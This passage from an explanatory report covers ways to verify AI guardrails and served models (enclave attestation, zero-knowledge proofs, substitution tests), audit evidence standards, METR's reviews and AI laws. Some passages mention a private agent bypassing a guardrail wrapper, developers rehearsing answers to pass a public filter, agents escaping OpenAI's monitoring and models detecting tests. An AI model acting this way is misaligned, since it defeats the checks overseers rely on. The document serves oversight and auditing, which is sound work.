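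4. The user checks the signature, compares the measurement with one computed from the program's published source code, and compares the second hash with a hash of the input and reply.

The hardware signs whatever data the program gives it, so the second hash proves nothing by itself. Users can rely on it only because the measurement identifies the program and the program's public code shows that it hashes the real input and reply. If the code were secret, users could learn much less from the attestation.

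### A public wrapper around a private agent

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to guardrails when the agent's developer isn't trusted. For example, a developer might run a financial advice bot on the messaging service Telegram and advertise that a filter checks every answer. A careless or dishonest developer could skip the filter, weaken it, or send answers that never went through it. Users can't inspect the bot to find out, because the developer wants to keep its system prompt and other workings secret.

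The solution is to split the software in two. A public program, the wrapper, contains the guardrail and its settings, and handles all of the agent's inputs and outputs, including tool calls. The wrapper loads first, and the hardware measures it. The developer then loads the private agent, which the measurement does not cover. Users can therefore check the wrapper without seeing the agent.

Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using GPT-5.1 as its model and an enclave on Amazon's cloud. They tried two guardrails, Llama Guard 3 and Loki. Loki picks out the factual claims in an answer and checks them by searching the web.

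They then simulated tampering by changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation in 100, and the reply shown to the user in another 100. The user's checks caught all 210 changes. The cryptography should make such changes almost impossible to miss, so the result mainly shows that the software works as designed. None of the trials involved attacking the enclave itself or trying to bypass the wrapper from inside.

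Running in the enclave made replies and guardrail checks 25% to 38% slower on average. A Llama Guard check, for example, took 0.55 seconds instead of 0.42. Each attestation added about 100 milliseconds, and a user could verify it in five milliseconds.

The machine used for the enclave cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for the machine OpenClaw otherwise needs, but the difference is about $130 a month. The enclave needs a larger machine because it has to hold the guardrail and all its supporting software in memory. A developer who already rents a large machine would pay a smaller premium.

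In the Telegram demonstration, users can ask the bot for an attestation in the chat. Unlike the full design, this version hashes only the reply, not the question, so a dishonest developer could obtain an attested "Yes, that's safe" in answer to a harmless question and present it as the answer to a dangerous one.

### A valid proof with a harmful answer

In the same experiments, Llama Guard caught only 54% of the unsafe cases. The other 46% would have passed, and the user could still have received a valid proof that the filter had run. Of the cases Llama Guard labelled safe, 13% were unsafe. Loki missed 19% of the false answers and wrongly rejected 39% of the true ones.

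The attestation works correctly in all these cases. It is strong evidence that the guardrail ran on the interaction, and because the wrapper's code is public, users can also see what the system does when the filter flags something. But it provides no evidence that the outcome obeyed the rule. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise proof of a guardrail as proof of safety. A user who sees a "verified" badge on financial advice is likely to think somebody has verified the advice.

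A better filter would narrow the gap, although no filter enforces rules about meaning perfectly. The design also helps dishonest developers. Users can check the measurement only if the guardrail is public, so a developer can download it and test misleading answers on it until one passes. He is better placed than the outside testers who attacked Anthropic's filters, because he controls the agent and can practise in private. Jin and colleagues suggest that users insist on guardrails that researchers have tested thoroughly, which would help, but the developer could rehearse against those too.

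The wrapper may also have flaws. The private agent runs in the same enclave, and if it can execute arbitrary commands there, it might bypass the guardrail. The measurement would still be the same, because the hardware takes it before the agent loads. Jin and colleagues propose limiting the private part of the agent to text, such as prompts, but then developers who want to keep their code secret couldn't use the system.

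Users also have to trust Amazon, whose system measures the program and protects the signing key, and any outside services that the wrapper calls. In the experiments, these services included the filter, Llama Guard. It ran outside the enclave, and the wrapper called it through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many model providers. The attestation therefore covers the code that sends text to OpenRouter and acts on the verdict, but not the model that produced it. A simple limit on tools, such as a cap on payments, avoids this problem because the whole guardrail can fit inside the enclave.

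### Enclaves in commercial use

Several companies already sell access to models that run in enclaves, but for privacy rather than to prove that a guardrail ran. Before sending a prompt, a customer can check that only published code will be able to read it. In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, Miller (2026) names Phala, NEAR AI and Venice as providers and reports that OpenAI said in November that it was testing the idea. Phala was handling 40 to 75 billion tokens a day from OpenRouter alone until 11 November, when OpenRouter disconnected it after a breach.

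The Phala server that attackers breached was running in a bypass mode meant for developers, so the enclave wasn't protecting it. At NEAR AI the enclave was working, but an attacker used flaws in the company's software to run malicious code inside it. Attestation shows which program started, but somebody still has to read that program to find its faults. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software these services use, from 2025. Volunteers do most of the checking. One group noticed in August that some of NEAR AI's controls required no password, but missed the two further weaknesses that the attacker exploited in November.

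Researchers have also found ways to attack the hardware. A user who learns of such a flaw can reject attestations from the affected versions, because the measurement covers the low-level software the enclave starts with.

### Tying a model to a test it took

An enclave can also link a reply to a test result. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for cases in which a model's provider and its auditor don't trust each other. The provider loads the encrypted model into an enclave, and the auditor loads the encrypted test. Neither sees the other's material, so the provider can't train the model on the questions. The enclave runs the test, then publishes the score in a public log, along with hashes of the model and the test.

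The provider later runs the model for users in another enclave, which stops if the model's hash differs from that of the audited model. Each reply comes with an attestation that links the model, the prompt, the reply and the score. Customers would then know that they are using the version that was tested. Schnabl and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car's operator, who could prove in court after an accident that the model driving the car was the audited one.

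The score describes the model's behaviour across the whole test, so an accurate attestation could still accompany a toxic reply. In the prototype, a small Llama model failed to refuse and produced toxic text in 2.4% of cases on one benchmark. The score does provide information about quality, which proof that a guardrail ran does not. A developer could combine the two methods by auditing the filter in an enclave, so that each reply comes with proof that the filter ran and the filter's measured miss rate.

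The prototype produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the same model on a graphics processor, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. Most of the difference arose because Amazon's enclaves ran on ordinary processors. The enclave itself only about doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expected the overhead to be as low as fivefold on graphics processors that support enclaves. Commercial services now use such processors.

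### Proof without trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip maker or cloud company. It shows that a calculation produced a particular result without revealing the secret numbers used in it. For a language model, these are the weights, the billions of numbers set during training.

The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights. For each reply, it records the intermediate numbers the model computed and proves that they satisfy the equations that define the model. There are too many equations to check individually, so the verifier checks random combinations of them. If even one equation is false, a random combination will almost certainly be false.

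Until recently this was far too slow for large models. *DiFR* (2025) reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. A model makes one pass for each token it writes, so proving a 2,000-token reply would have taken more than 18 days.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, which Anthropic and outside collaborators released on 2 November 2026. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for any one token. FlashProve can prove about 110 tokens a second on one H100 graphics processor, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026)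 reports that an older system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model.

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a rival system and compares the two.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Main model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Proving cost, relative to running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Longest text proved, in tokens | 1,024 | 16,384 |
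| Size of a proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | 21 seconds on one processor thread | 19 seconds on one processor core |
| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No |
| Part of the reply covered | One token by default | Every token |

The two cost ratios use different baselines, so they don't show that Sable is more efficient. Solberg puts its cost at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. That could be affordable for a disputed medical answer, but not for every message on a free chatbot.

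The last row matters most in a dispute. FlashProve's default setting proves only that one token was the model's top choice after a given stretch of text. Another setting checks every token of a reply, but against a looser standard. Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the point where the model stopped. But its proofs reveal a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would be enough to leak a secret model, so for now Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

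Neither system can prove replies from an ordinary chatbot. Models usually run on arithmetic whose rounding varies slightly with the hardware and the number of requests handled at once. A proof needs exact results, so both systems use a version of the model that computes only with whole numbers. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the top choices of FlashProve's whole-number model at every token. To make its replies provable, a provider would have to serve the whole-number version. The loss of quality may be small, since Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard tests.

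A proof also shows only that the reply came from the model with a given fingerprint. Anyone can compute an open model's fingerprint from its published weights, but if the model is secret, somebody has to establish what it is, for example by having an evaluator test the model with that fingerprint.

The software that checks the proofs could contain mistakes too. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that their method is sound. But Help Net Security reports that they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

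FlashProve and Sable prove which model produced a reply, but they don't prove that a guardrail checked it. A filter such as Llama Guard is itself a language model, so the same mathematics could in principle prove what verdict it gave, and a small filter should take less computation to prove than a large model. The provider would also have to prove that it withheld the replies the filter rejected. The proof would still be valid if the filter missed something it should have caught.

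Anthropic has not announced plans to add FlashProve to its commercial services, and it labels the code an unmaintained research project, according to Ticong. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposes a design in which commercial services would generate proofs in the background, so users wouldn't have to wait for them. The design aims to limit an honest service's failures to produce a proof to at most about one in a million responses.

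*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster method that commits to all the intermediate numbers but reveals only those along one path through the network. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds on a model for which zkLLM needed 388 seconds. The method is closer to a spot check than a full proof, because it could miss an error elsewhere in the network.

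### Has the provider swapped the model?

A provider or reseller might save money by answering with a cheaper model than the one it advertises. The substitute may refuse different requests, so earlier tests of the advertised model would no longer apply. Outsiders can look for a swap by sending the same prompts to the suspect service and to one they trust, then comparing the replies statistically. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tested this approach on 16 models and used it to estimate the share of requests that went to a substitute.

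A test for model substitution can mistake an honest change of settings for a substitution. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that its test flagged 78% of real substitutions and only 8% of cases in which the same model ran at a slightly different temperature, and concludes that the test can distinguish the two. But the test also flagged 61% of cases in which the same model was only set to reason for more or less time, so an accusation based on it needs further evidence. Substitutions within a family of similar models are especially hard to detect.

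These comparisons show what a service usually does, but can't identify the model behind one disputed reply. A provider that recognises the test prompts could also send them to the advertised model and everything else to the substitute.

Another method does work for a single reply. The provider saves a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activity as it generates the reply. A checker who has the weights then repeats the calculation and compares the results, allowing for rounding differences. This takes much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, but Solberg notes that the check is approximate. If the weights aren't public, the provider must also share them with the checker.

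### The methods compared

| Method | What it can establish | Whom or what one must still trust | In use by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of guardrail | A known public guardrail program ran on this reply | The enclave's maker or cloud provider, outside model services, the wrapper's code and the filter's accuracy | Demonstration only, though companies sell enclave services for privacy |
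| Attestable audit | The model that wrote this reply got a stated score on a stated test | The enclave's maker or cloud provider, and the auditor's choice of test | Prototype with a small model |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The model behind a published fingerprint produced this reply, or one token of it | The cryptography, the checking software, and whoever identifies a secret model | Research prototypes |
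| Statistical comparison of replies | The service as a whole probably does or doesn't run the advertised model | The service used for comparison, and the provider not to treat test prompts differently | Research method that needs no help from the provider |
| Fingerprint of internal activity | The stated model probably wrote this reply | A checker who has the weights | Research method |

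## What audit evidence would establish compliance?

Auditors reach conclusions about whole periods, usually from the audited company's own records. A school that wants to know how a chatbot treated its pupils for half a year would learn little from proof that a filter ran on one reply. Auditors need a specific claim, a criterion for deciding whether the claim is true, and evidence. The claim "our assistant is safe for teenagers" is too vague to audit, because two honest auditors could read the same conversations and disagree about what would make it false.

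PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the American standard on audit evidence, defines it as any information an auditor uses to reach a conclusion, including information that contradicts management. The auditor needs enough reliable evidence that is relevant to the claim, and a larger quantity can't make up for poor quality. If a company's press office picks 50 conversations in which the assistant behaved well, another 500 picked the same way add almost nothing. In general, the PCAOB treats evidence as more reliable if it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company, if the auditor obtains it directly, or if it is an original record instead of a copy.

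### Asking, watching, reading and repeating

In its standard on internal controls, the PCAOB ranks four ways of testing a control, from the weakest evidence to the strongest. An auditor could apply them to a self-harm filter as follows:

1. Inquiry: ask the engineers whether the filter was on from January to June.
2. Observation: watch it process live conversations one afternoon in May.
3. Inspection: read the history of its settings and the verdicts it logged.
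4. Re-performance: run the archived version of the filter on stored conversations and compare its verdicts with the logged ones.

Inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a control works, because the engineers may be mistaken or have a reason to mislead. Observation covers only the time the auditor is watching, and the PCAOB warns that people may perform a task differently when watched. Inspection depends on the records being genuine.

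An auditor can re-perform a filter's checks by running the archived filter again on the saved conversations. This works better for a filter than for the model behind it, because a filter normally gives the same text the same verdict. If the new verdicts match the log, the auditor has good evidence that the log is accurate. But the archived filter will also repeat its old mistakes, so someone still has to read conversations and decide whether the verdicts were right.

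The PCAOB also notes that it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it works. One clear failure may be enough to show that a control is failing, but showing that it works requires tests across the whole period.

### One date or a whole period

Many software companies give customers a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines the company's controls under standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers whether, on a given date, the company had described its system fairly and designed suitable controls. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls operated effectively over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the accountant's tests and their results.

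A SOC 2 Type 2 report is much stronger evidence than a Type 1 report for a claim about January to June. But SOC 2 covers security and, if the company chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A chatbot's advice to a distressed teenager doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, so a customer should check whether the guardrail is among the tested controls and read any exceptions.

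A gap at Anthropic shows the difference between examining a safeguard's design and testing its operation. The company deployed filters against biological weapons in May 2025 but did not run them on its contractors' conversations until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An auditor who examined only the filters' design in December 2025 might have found nothing wrong. Testing their operation could have exposed the gap, but only if the auditor sampled contractors' conversations as well as customers'.

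### Making a claim testable

Suppose a company claims that from January to June its assistant gave no instructions for self-harm to users under 18. Several of these words need a definition before anyone can test the claim.

"The assistant" could mean the app, the website, the voice service, or a model that other firms build into their products, so the auditor needs a list of which ones count. "Gave" should mean that the user saw the reply, so a reply counts even if the filter removed it after two seconds, but not if the filter blocked it before it appeared.

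"Instructions" needs a written definition, with examples of what does and doesn't count. The definition might include any practical detail about a method that a reader could act on, even inside a story or after a warning, and exclude crisis-line numbers, first aid and general discussion. Two trained reviewers can judge each reply separately, with a third to settle disagreements. The auditor should fix the definition before anyone reads a conversation, because otherwise the company could argue for a narrower one after seeing the results.

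Age is harder to establish because the company may have only the birthday a user typed in and a guess made by software. A 15-year-old who claimed to be 21 is covered by the original claim but missing from the company's list of minors. The auditor can examine every account, which is expensive, or limit the claim to accounts that the company had classified as under 18. The narrower claim is reasonable if the report states the limit prominently. The auditor should also check the classification, for example by looking for accounts classified as adult whose users mention being in a school year for 15-year-olds.

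A testable version would read: "Between 1 January and 30 June, in conversations on the app and website with accounts then classified as under 18, the assistant displayed no reply that met the agreed definition of self-harm instructions." A sample can support the claim that there were no such replies, but can't prove it.

### Gathering the evidence

The auditor first needs a dated history of every setting that affected these conversations, including the model, system prompt, filter, blocking threshold and age-estimation software. It should come directly from the system that installs changes, because a summary written for the audit could omit some changes. Suppose the history shows a new model on 10 March and a six-hour filter outage on 4 May. Because the claim covers every day, the auditor has to test the arrangements before and after 10 March and examine the outage separately. By contrast,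 when auditors give an opinion on financial controls as they stand at year end, the PCAOB lets them skip controls that the company replaced earlier, if the new ones have run long enough to test.

The auditor next needs the full set of conversations. The PCAOB requires auditors who use a company's information to test whether it is accurate and complete, or to test the controls meant to ensure that. For a chat log, that means comparing it with independent records and checking that it contains the test requests the auditor secretly sent. The auditor also has to start early. If the company deletes conversations after 30 days, an auditor who arrives in July will find only June's. It would be better to appoint the auditor before January and have the company preserve what the audit will need.

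Suppose the log contains 40 million conversations with accounts classified as under 18. A simple random sample would be a poor way to look for rare violations. If the auditor reads 3,000 conversations and finds no violation, the rule of three puts the violation rate below 0.1%, which still allows up to 40,000 violations. Reading 30,000 without finding one would lower that to 4,000.

The auditor can do much better with a screening model that flags any conversation that might concern self-harm. The screen should be very sensitive, since a false alarm takes a reviewer only a few minutes to read. Suppose it flags 60,000 conversations. Reviewers can read all of them, an option the PCAOB gives for significant risks when other ways of selecting items would not provide enough evidence. At four minutes each, this would take 4,000 hours, or about two people working full-time for a year. Having two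 reviewers read each conversation would double that.

The auditor also needs to know how often the screen misses violations. One way to find out is to write 300 realistic conversations that contain violations and mix them in with the real ones. If the screen flags all 300, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that its miss rate for similar conversations is below 1%. Any real violation of the same kind would then have had at least a 99% chance of being among the 60,000 conversations that the reviewers read. If the reviewers found none, that is strong evidence that there were no violations of this kind.

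Real conversations may not be "of the same kind" as the invented ones. A screen that catches every invented conversation may miss a real one in which a teenager uses slang the testers didn't know. So the auditor should also read a random sample of the conversations the screen did not flag. A sample of 30,000 gives the auditor a 95% chance of finding any blind spot that affects at least 4,000 conversations, but could easily miss a rarer one.

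Reviewers can add conversations that look risky, such as those that users reported or that scored just below the filter's threshold. These are good places to find violations, but the PCAOB does not allow auditors to project results from hand-picked items to the whole. If two of 200 such conversations contain violations, reviewers cannot conclude that the service's violation rate is 1%.

Reviewers would be reading children's most private conversations, so they should work on the company's premises and see only transcripts with names removed. Everyone involved should agree beforehand what to do if a reviewer finds a child who is currently in danger.

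Auditors can get evidence that doesn't depend on the company's records by sending their own test requests. Testers can open accounts that give an age under 18 and ask for help the rules forbid, in several languages and over long conversations. They should test every month, because a test in July is little evidence of how the model behaved in January, and they shouldn't announce the dates. The PCAOB likewise tells auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that companies can't predict them. A pass is weaker evidence if the model seems to have detected the test.

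Finally, the auditor examines exceptions, which are occasions when a control did not work as described. For each one, the file should show when the company noticed, what it changed, whether it contacted anyone affected and whether it looked for similar cases. About 55,000 of the 40 million conversations would have taken place during the six-hour outage, and the auditor could search those with an even more sensitive screen. Complaints from parents and reports from hospitals deserve particular attention because they come from outside the company.

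Management should also sign a statement that it has disclosed every failure it knows of. The PCAOB requires a similar statement in financial audits and treats a refusal to sign as a restriction on the audit. The statement is weak evidence by itself, since it is only an answer to an inquiry, but it makes hiding a failure riskier for whoever signs.

### What each result would allow

| What the auditor finds | What the auditor can conclude |
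|---|---|
| The records appear complete, reviewers find no violation, and the screen flags all 300 invented cases | The evidence strongly supports the claim, except for kinds of violation that the invented cases did not resemble |
| The same, but the filter was off for six hours | The claim about replies may still be true, but a claim that the filter ran throughout would be false |
| One confirmed violation | The claim is false, however low the failure rate |
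| No violation in the records, but a test account received instructions | The guardrail can fail, so the auditor should search real conversations for the same failure before reaching a conclusion |
| No violation in the records, but some test conversations are missing from the log | No conclusion about the whole period, because other missing conversations may contain violations |
| The company has deleted January to March | At most, a conclusion about April to June |
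| Reviewers cannot agree whether a reply meets the definition | The answer depends on the definition, and the audit report should describe the disagreement |

One violation in 40 million conversations would make a claim of no violations false, even though the guardrail might be excellent. A company that wants an honest claim it can defend should therefore promise a low violation rate and a quick response. Conversely, under the PCAOB standard, the severity of a weakness depends on the harm it could allow, whether or not any has occurred. A filter that ignores one language has a serious weakness even if no teenager has yet used that language to ask about self-harm.

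If the company restricts the auditor's work, for example by withholding the flagged conversations, the auditor should not guess what the missing evidence would show. In a financial audit, the PCAOB requires the auditor to decline to give an opinion or withdraw.

### The access auditors need

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of the companies that build the most advanced models. At higher levels, auditors get more access and rely less on the company's own statements. Miles Brundage works at AVERI, which promotes such audits, and his co-authors come from universities, AI evaluators and other groups.

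| Level | Length | Typical access | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and a little internal information | Yes |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to the internals of key systems, safety documents, records of decisions and past incidents, and staff interviews | Expected by mid-2026 |
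| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and authority to examine any area of concern | No |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full understanding of systems, hardware and governance, enough to detect active deception | No |

They want every developer of such models to start with AAL-1, and the leading few to aim for AAL-2 soon. Audits at these two levels can find honest mistakes but are less likely to detect fraud. A customer who reads a favourable AAL-1 report still has to assume that the company did not deliberately mislead the auditor.

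Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one product can give a false impression of the rest. They call one version of this error "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines the best-behaved system and misses a riskier one. An audit that narrow could have missed the contractor conversations at Anthropic.

Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels would not by themselves settle the claim about self-harm. The typical access they list for AAL-1 and AAL-2 includes test logs and information about past incidents, but not a sample of users' conversations. An auditor could therefore complete a moderate-assurance audit without reading any conversations with teenagers. A company that wants to prove a claim about past conversations has to include access to them in the audit contract.

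Because AI systems change often, Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit finding state the conditions it depends on and expire automatically when those conditions change. For the self-harm filter, the report could name the model and filter versions it covers, so a customer in August can check whether those versions are still in use.

### METR's reviews

METR has come closest to this kind of audit at several leading companies. The 2026 entries in METR's *Updates* include four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and two exercises in which staff tried to defeat internal monitoring, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI.

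For a review in March, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then revised the report, and METR (2026) published separate reviews of the two versions and explained the differences. Readers can therefore see what changed during the review, which a single final report would not show.

In May, METR found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the company's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all the work involved.

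For its review of the next report, from August, METR saw the public and private versions and other internal data. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as reported in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Someone who read only the public version could not have discovered this.

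METR published a broader assessment of the acceleration the same day, 5 November, after spending about 11 weeks with Anthropic's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewing staff. It estimated that the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In informal polls, some employees had guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave these polls very little weight because staff had put little effort into their answers, and because faster individual work does not necessarily speed up the whole company equally. An auditor who relied on those guesses could have reached a very different conclusion.

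Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

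His reason is plausible, and the redactions did not stop METR from seeing the evidence. Readers of a financial audit don't see the auditor's working papers either, but they can take some confidence from binding standards and from PCAOB inspectors, who can review those papers. No comparable inspector checks METR's work, so the public has to rely on METR's reputation.

METR and Redwood Research had less freedom to publish after their exercise at OpenAI in July and August. Each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI's devices and could examine internal code and documents. They found several ways agents could escape the company's monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed the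 flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this when they published, so the only evidence for the fixes was OpenAI's answer to an inquiry.

The two groups also could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. An earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had a better arrangement. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states near the top that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to the conclusions. With such a statement, an evaluator can let readers know whether they are missing anything that matters without revealing secrets.

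### Proof drills

A company can find out whether its records are good enough before an auditor arrives. In The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, the technology manager Kostakis Bouzoukas proposes that firms regularly practise reconstructing one recent decision that an AI system influenced. In his example, an examiner asks a firm why the AI system it uses to sort customer complaints gave one safety complaint a low priority. The firm can produce an ethics statement and a chart of who is responsible for AI, but no record linking the complaint to the system's output, any human review and the final decision.

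In a proof drill, the firm has to assemble a small file on one case that an outsider can follow from start to finish. It contains:

- the input, the output, the action taken and any human edits, all with times
- the model version, instructions and settings in force, with approvals for important changes
- the main information that shaped the outcome, and where it came from
- the person responsible, the checks that took place, and any changes made afterwards

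Bouzoukas suggests giving firms 72 hours to produce the file as a starting point for some uses, with the limit depending on the risk. He would treat a missed deadline as a weakness to fix and retest, but not as proof of wrongdoing.

The drill is cheap to run, and it would quickly expose a company that doesn't record its filter's results. But it tests the records more than the guardrail. A company could pass by producing complete records of a conversation in which the assistant gave a child dangerous advice.

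The examiner should choose the case at random, because a firm that chooses its own will probably pick one with good records. A firm that has lost the records of one case in ten will still pass a single drill 90% of the time, and an examiner would need 29 drills to have a 95% chance of finding the problem. A dishonest firm might also forge the missing records during the 72 hours, which the examiner could detect if the firm had given hashes of its log to an outsider beforehand.

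### Who checks the auditor

A company that pays its auditor can hire a different one after a harsh report. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms, and wait for a period before moving between audit and industry jobs. They also call for urgent research into how to pay auditors so that they depend less on the companies they examine.

METR avoids part of this problem by relying on donations and taking no payment for its work. But it discloses that AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Donations also can't stop a company that dislikes a review from refusing access next time.

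Even well-established audit firms working under detailed standards sometimes sign opinions without enough evidence. PCAOB (2013) reported that its inspectors reviewed 309 audits in their 2010 inspections and found that in 46 of them, or 15%, the firm lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion on internal controls. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits may have been lower. A poorly supported opinion can also be correct.

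PCAOB's *Observations From 2010 Inspections of Domestic Annually Inspected Firms* (2012) reports that some audit firms tested controls partway through the year and then gathered too little evidence that the controls still worked at the end. An auditor who tested a chatbot's filter in May and signed a report covering June without checking for changes would be making the same mistake.

The PCAOB's recent inspections show a remarkable improvement at the largest accounting firms between 2024 and 2025. A post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) discusses whether the results are too good to be true. Inspectors may have reported fewer deficiencies because audits improved or because inspections became more lenient, and the count alone doesn't show which. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body to oversee AI auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation, but that body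 would also need some outside scrutiny.

### Cost and secrecy

In an audit like the one on self-harm, reading the 60,000 flagged conversations once would take 4,000 hours, and reading the random sample of 30,000 at two minutes each would take another 1,000. At $100 an hour, the reading would cost $500,000, before paying for test accounts and specialists. A company with 40 million such conversations in six months can probably afford this. A start-up with a thousandth of the traffic would have only about 60 flagged conversations to read, but would still have to pay for the invented cases and test accounts. Brundage and colleagues accept that the highest levels of assurance aren't worth their cost where a mistaken audit would do little harm.

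The objection about secrets is more serious for audits of how companies build their models. Companies worry that evaluators working inside could take information to rivals, and evaluators are also targets for hackers. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. Escorts and company-owned devices reduce these risks. Companies can also show the most sensitive material to only a few auditors. They can give the full report to their boards, and in some cases to regulators, and publish a shorter version.

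These concerns are a weaker reason to refuse an audit of what an assistant told teenagers. The auditor needs the conversations, the filter's decisions and a history of settings, and most of the confidential information in those records belongs to the users. The auditor doesn't need to know how the company trained its next model.

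## What do current laws require companies to show?

METR's reviews were voluntary. A law can make such reviews mandatory, but most AI laws now in force require evidence that is easier to produce than an audit. Companies must publish documents, keep records, or report incidents and totals to an official. Only a few laws let outsiders test a system or inspect the company that runs it.

### Published documents

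Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes SB 53, which California's governor signed on 29 September 2025, as the first US state law aimed specifically at frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the law's main duties. Developers must publish a safety framework, and a report on each new model before releasing it. They must also send their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services and report critical safety incidents to it.

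These documents carry more legal weight than a voluntary policy. A large developer that breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about following it, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The state's Attorney General enforces the penalties (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025). The penalties give developers a reason to write vaguely, because a promise to "apply appropriate safeguards" is very hard to break. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two versions.

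*California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) does not require an independent audit. It states an intent "to create more transparency" and adds that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. But it does protect employees who report dangers, and they may be best placed to notice that a published framework is false.

A second California law, SB 243, covers companion chatbots, which people use as friends or partners. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) explains that operators must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, which must include referring them to a crisis service. Operators must also publish details of the protocol on their websites.

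New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but is not yet in force. It takes effect in January 2027 for frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, according to GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor.

| | SB 53 (California) | SB 243 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | Since January 2026, with yearly reports from July 2027 | From January 2027 |
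| Must publish | Safety framework, and a report on each new model | Protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts | Safety protocols |
| Must report to the state | Critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Number of crisis referrals in the past year, and the protocols behind them | Safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Who can check | The Attorney General, with help from whistleblowers | The Office of Suicide Prevention receives the figures, and injured users can sue | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the Attorney General |

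### Records that companies must keep

None of these three laws makes a company keep a record of each conversation. The European Union's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as AI that sorts job applications, judges whether someone can repay a loan, or acts as a safety component in a medical device. A general chatbot usually isn't classed as high-risk, so the logging rules would not help someone who wants to know why Grok edited a photograph of her to remove her clothes.

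*Article 12* of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, monitoring it after sale, and enabling the organisation that uses it to monitor its operation. For most systems, the article does not list these events. It does not mention guardrail verdicts, model versions or the text of inputs and outputs.

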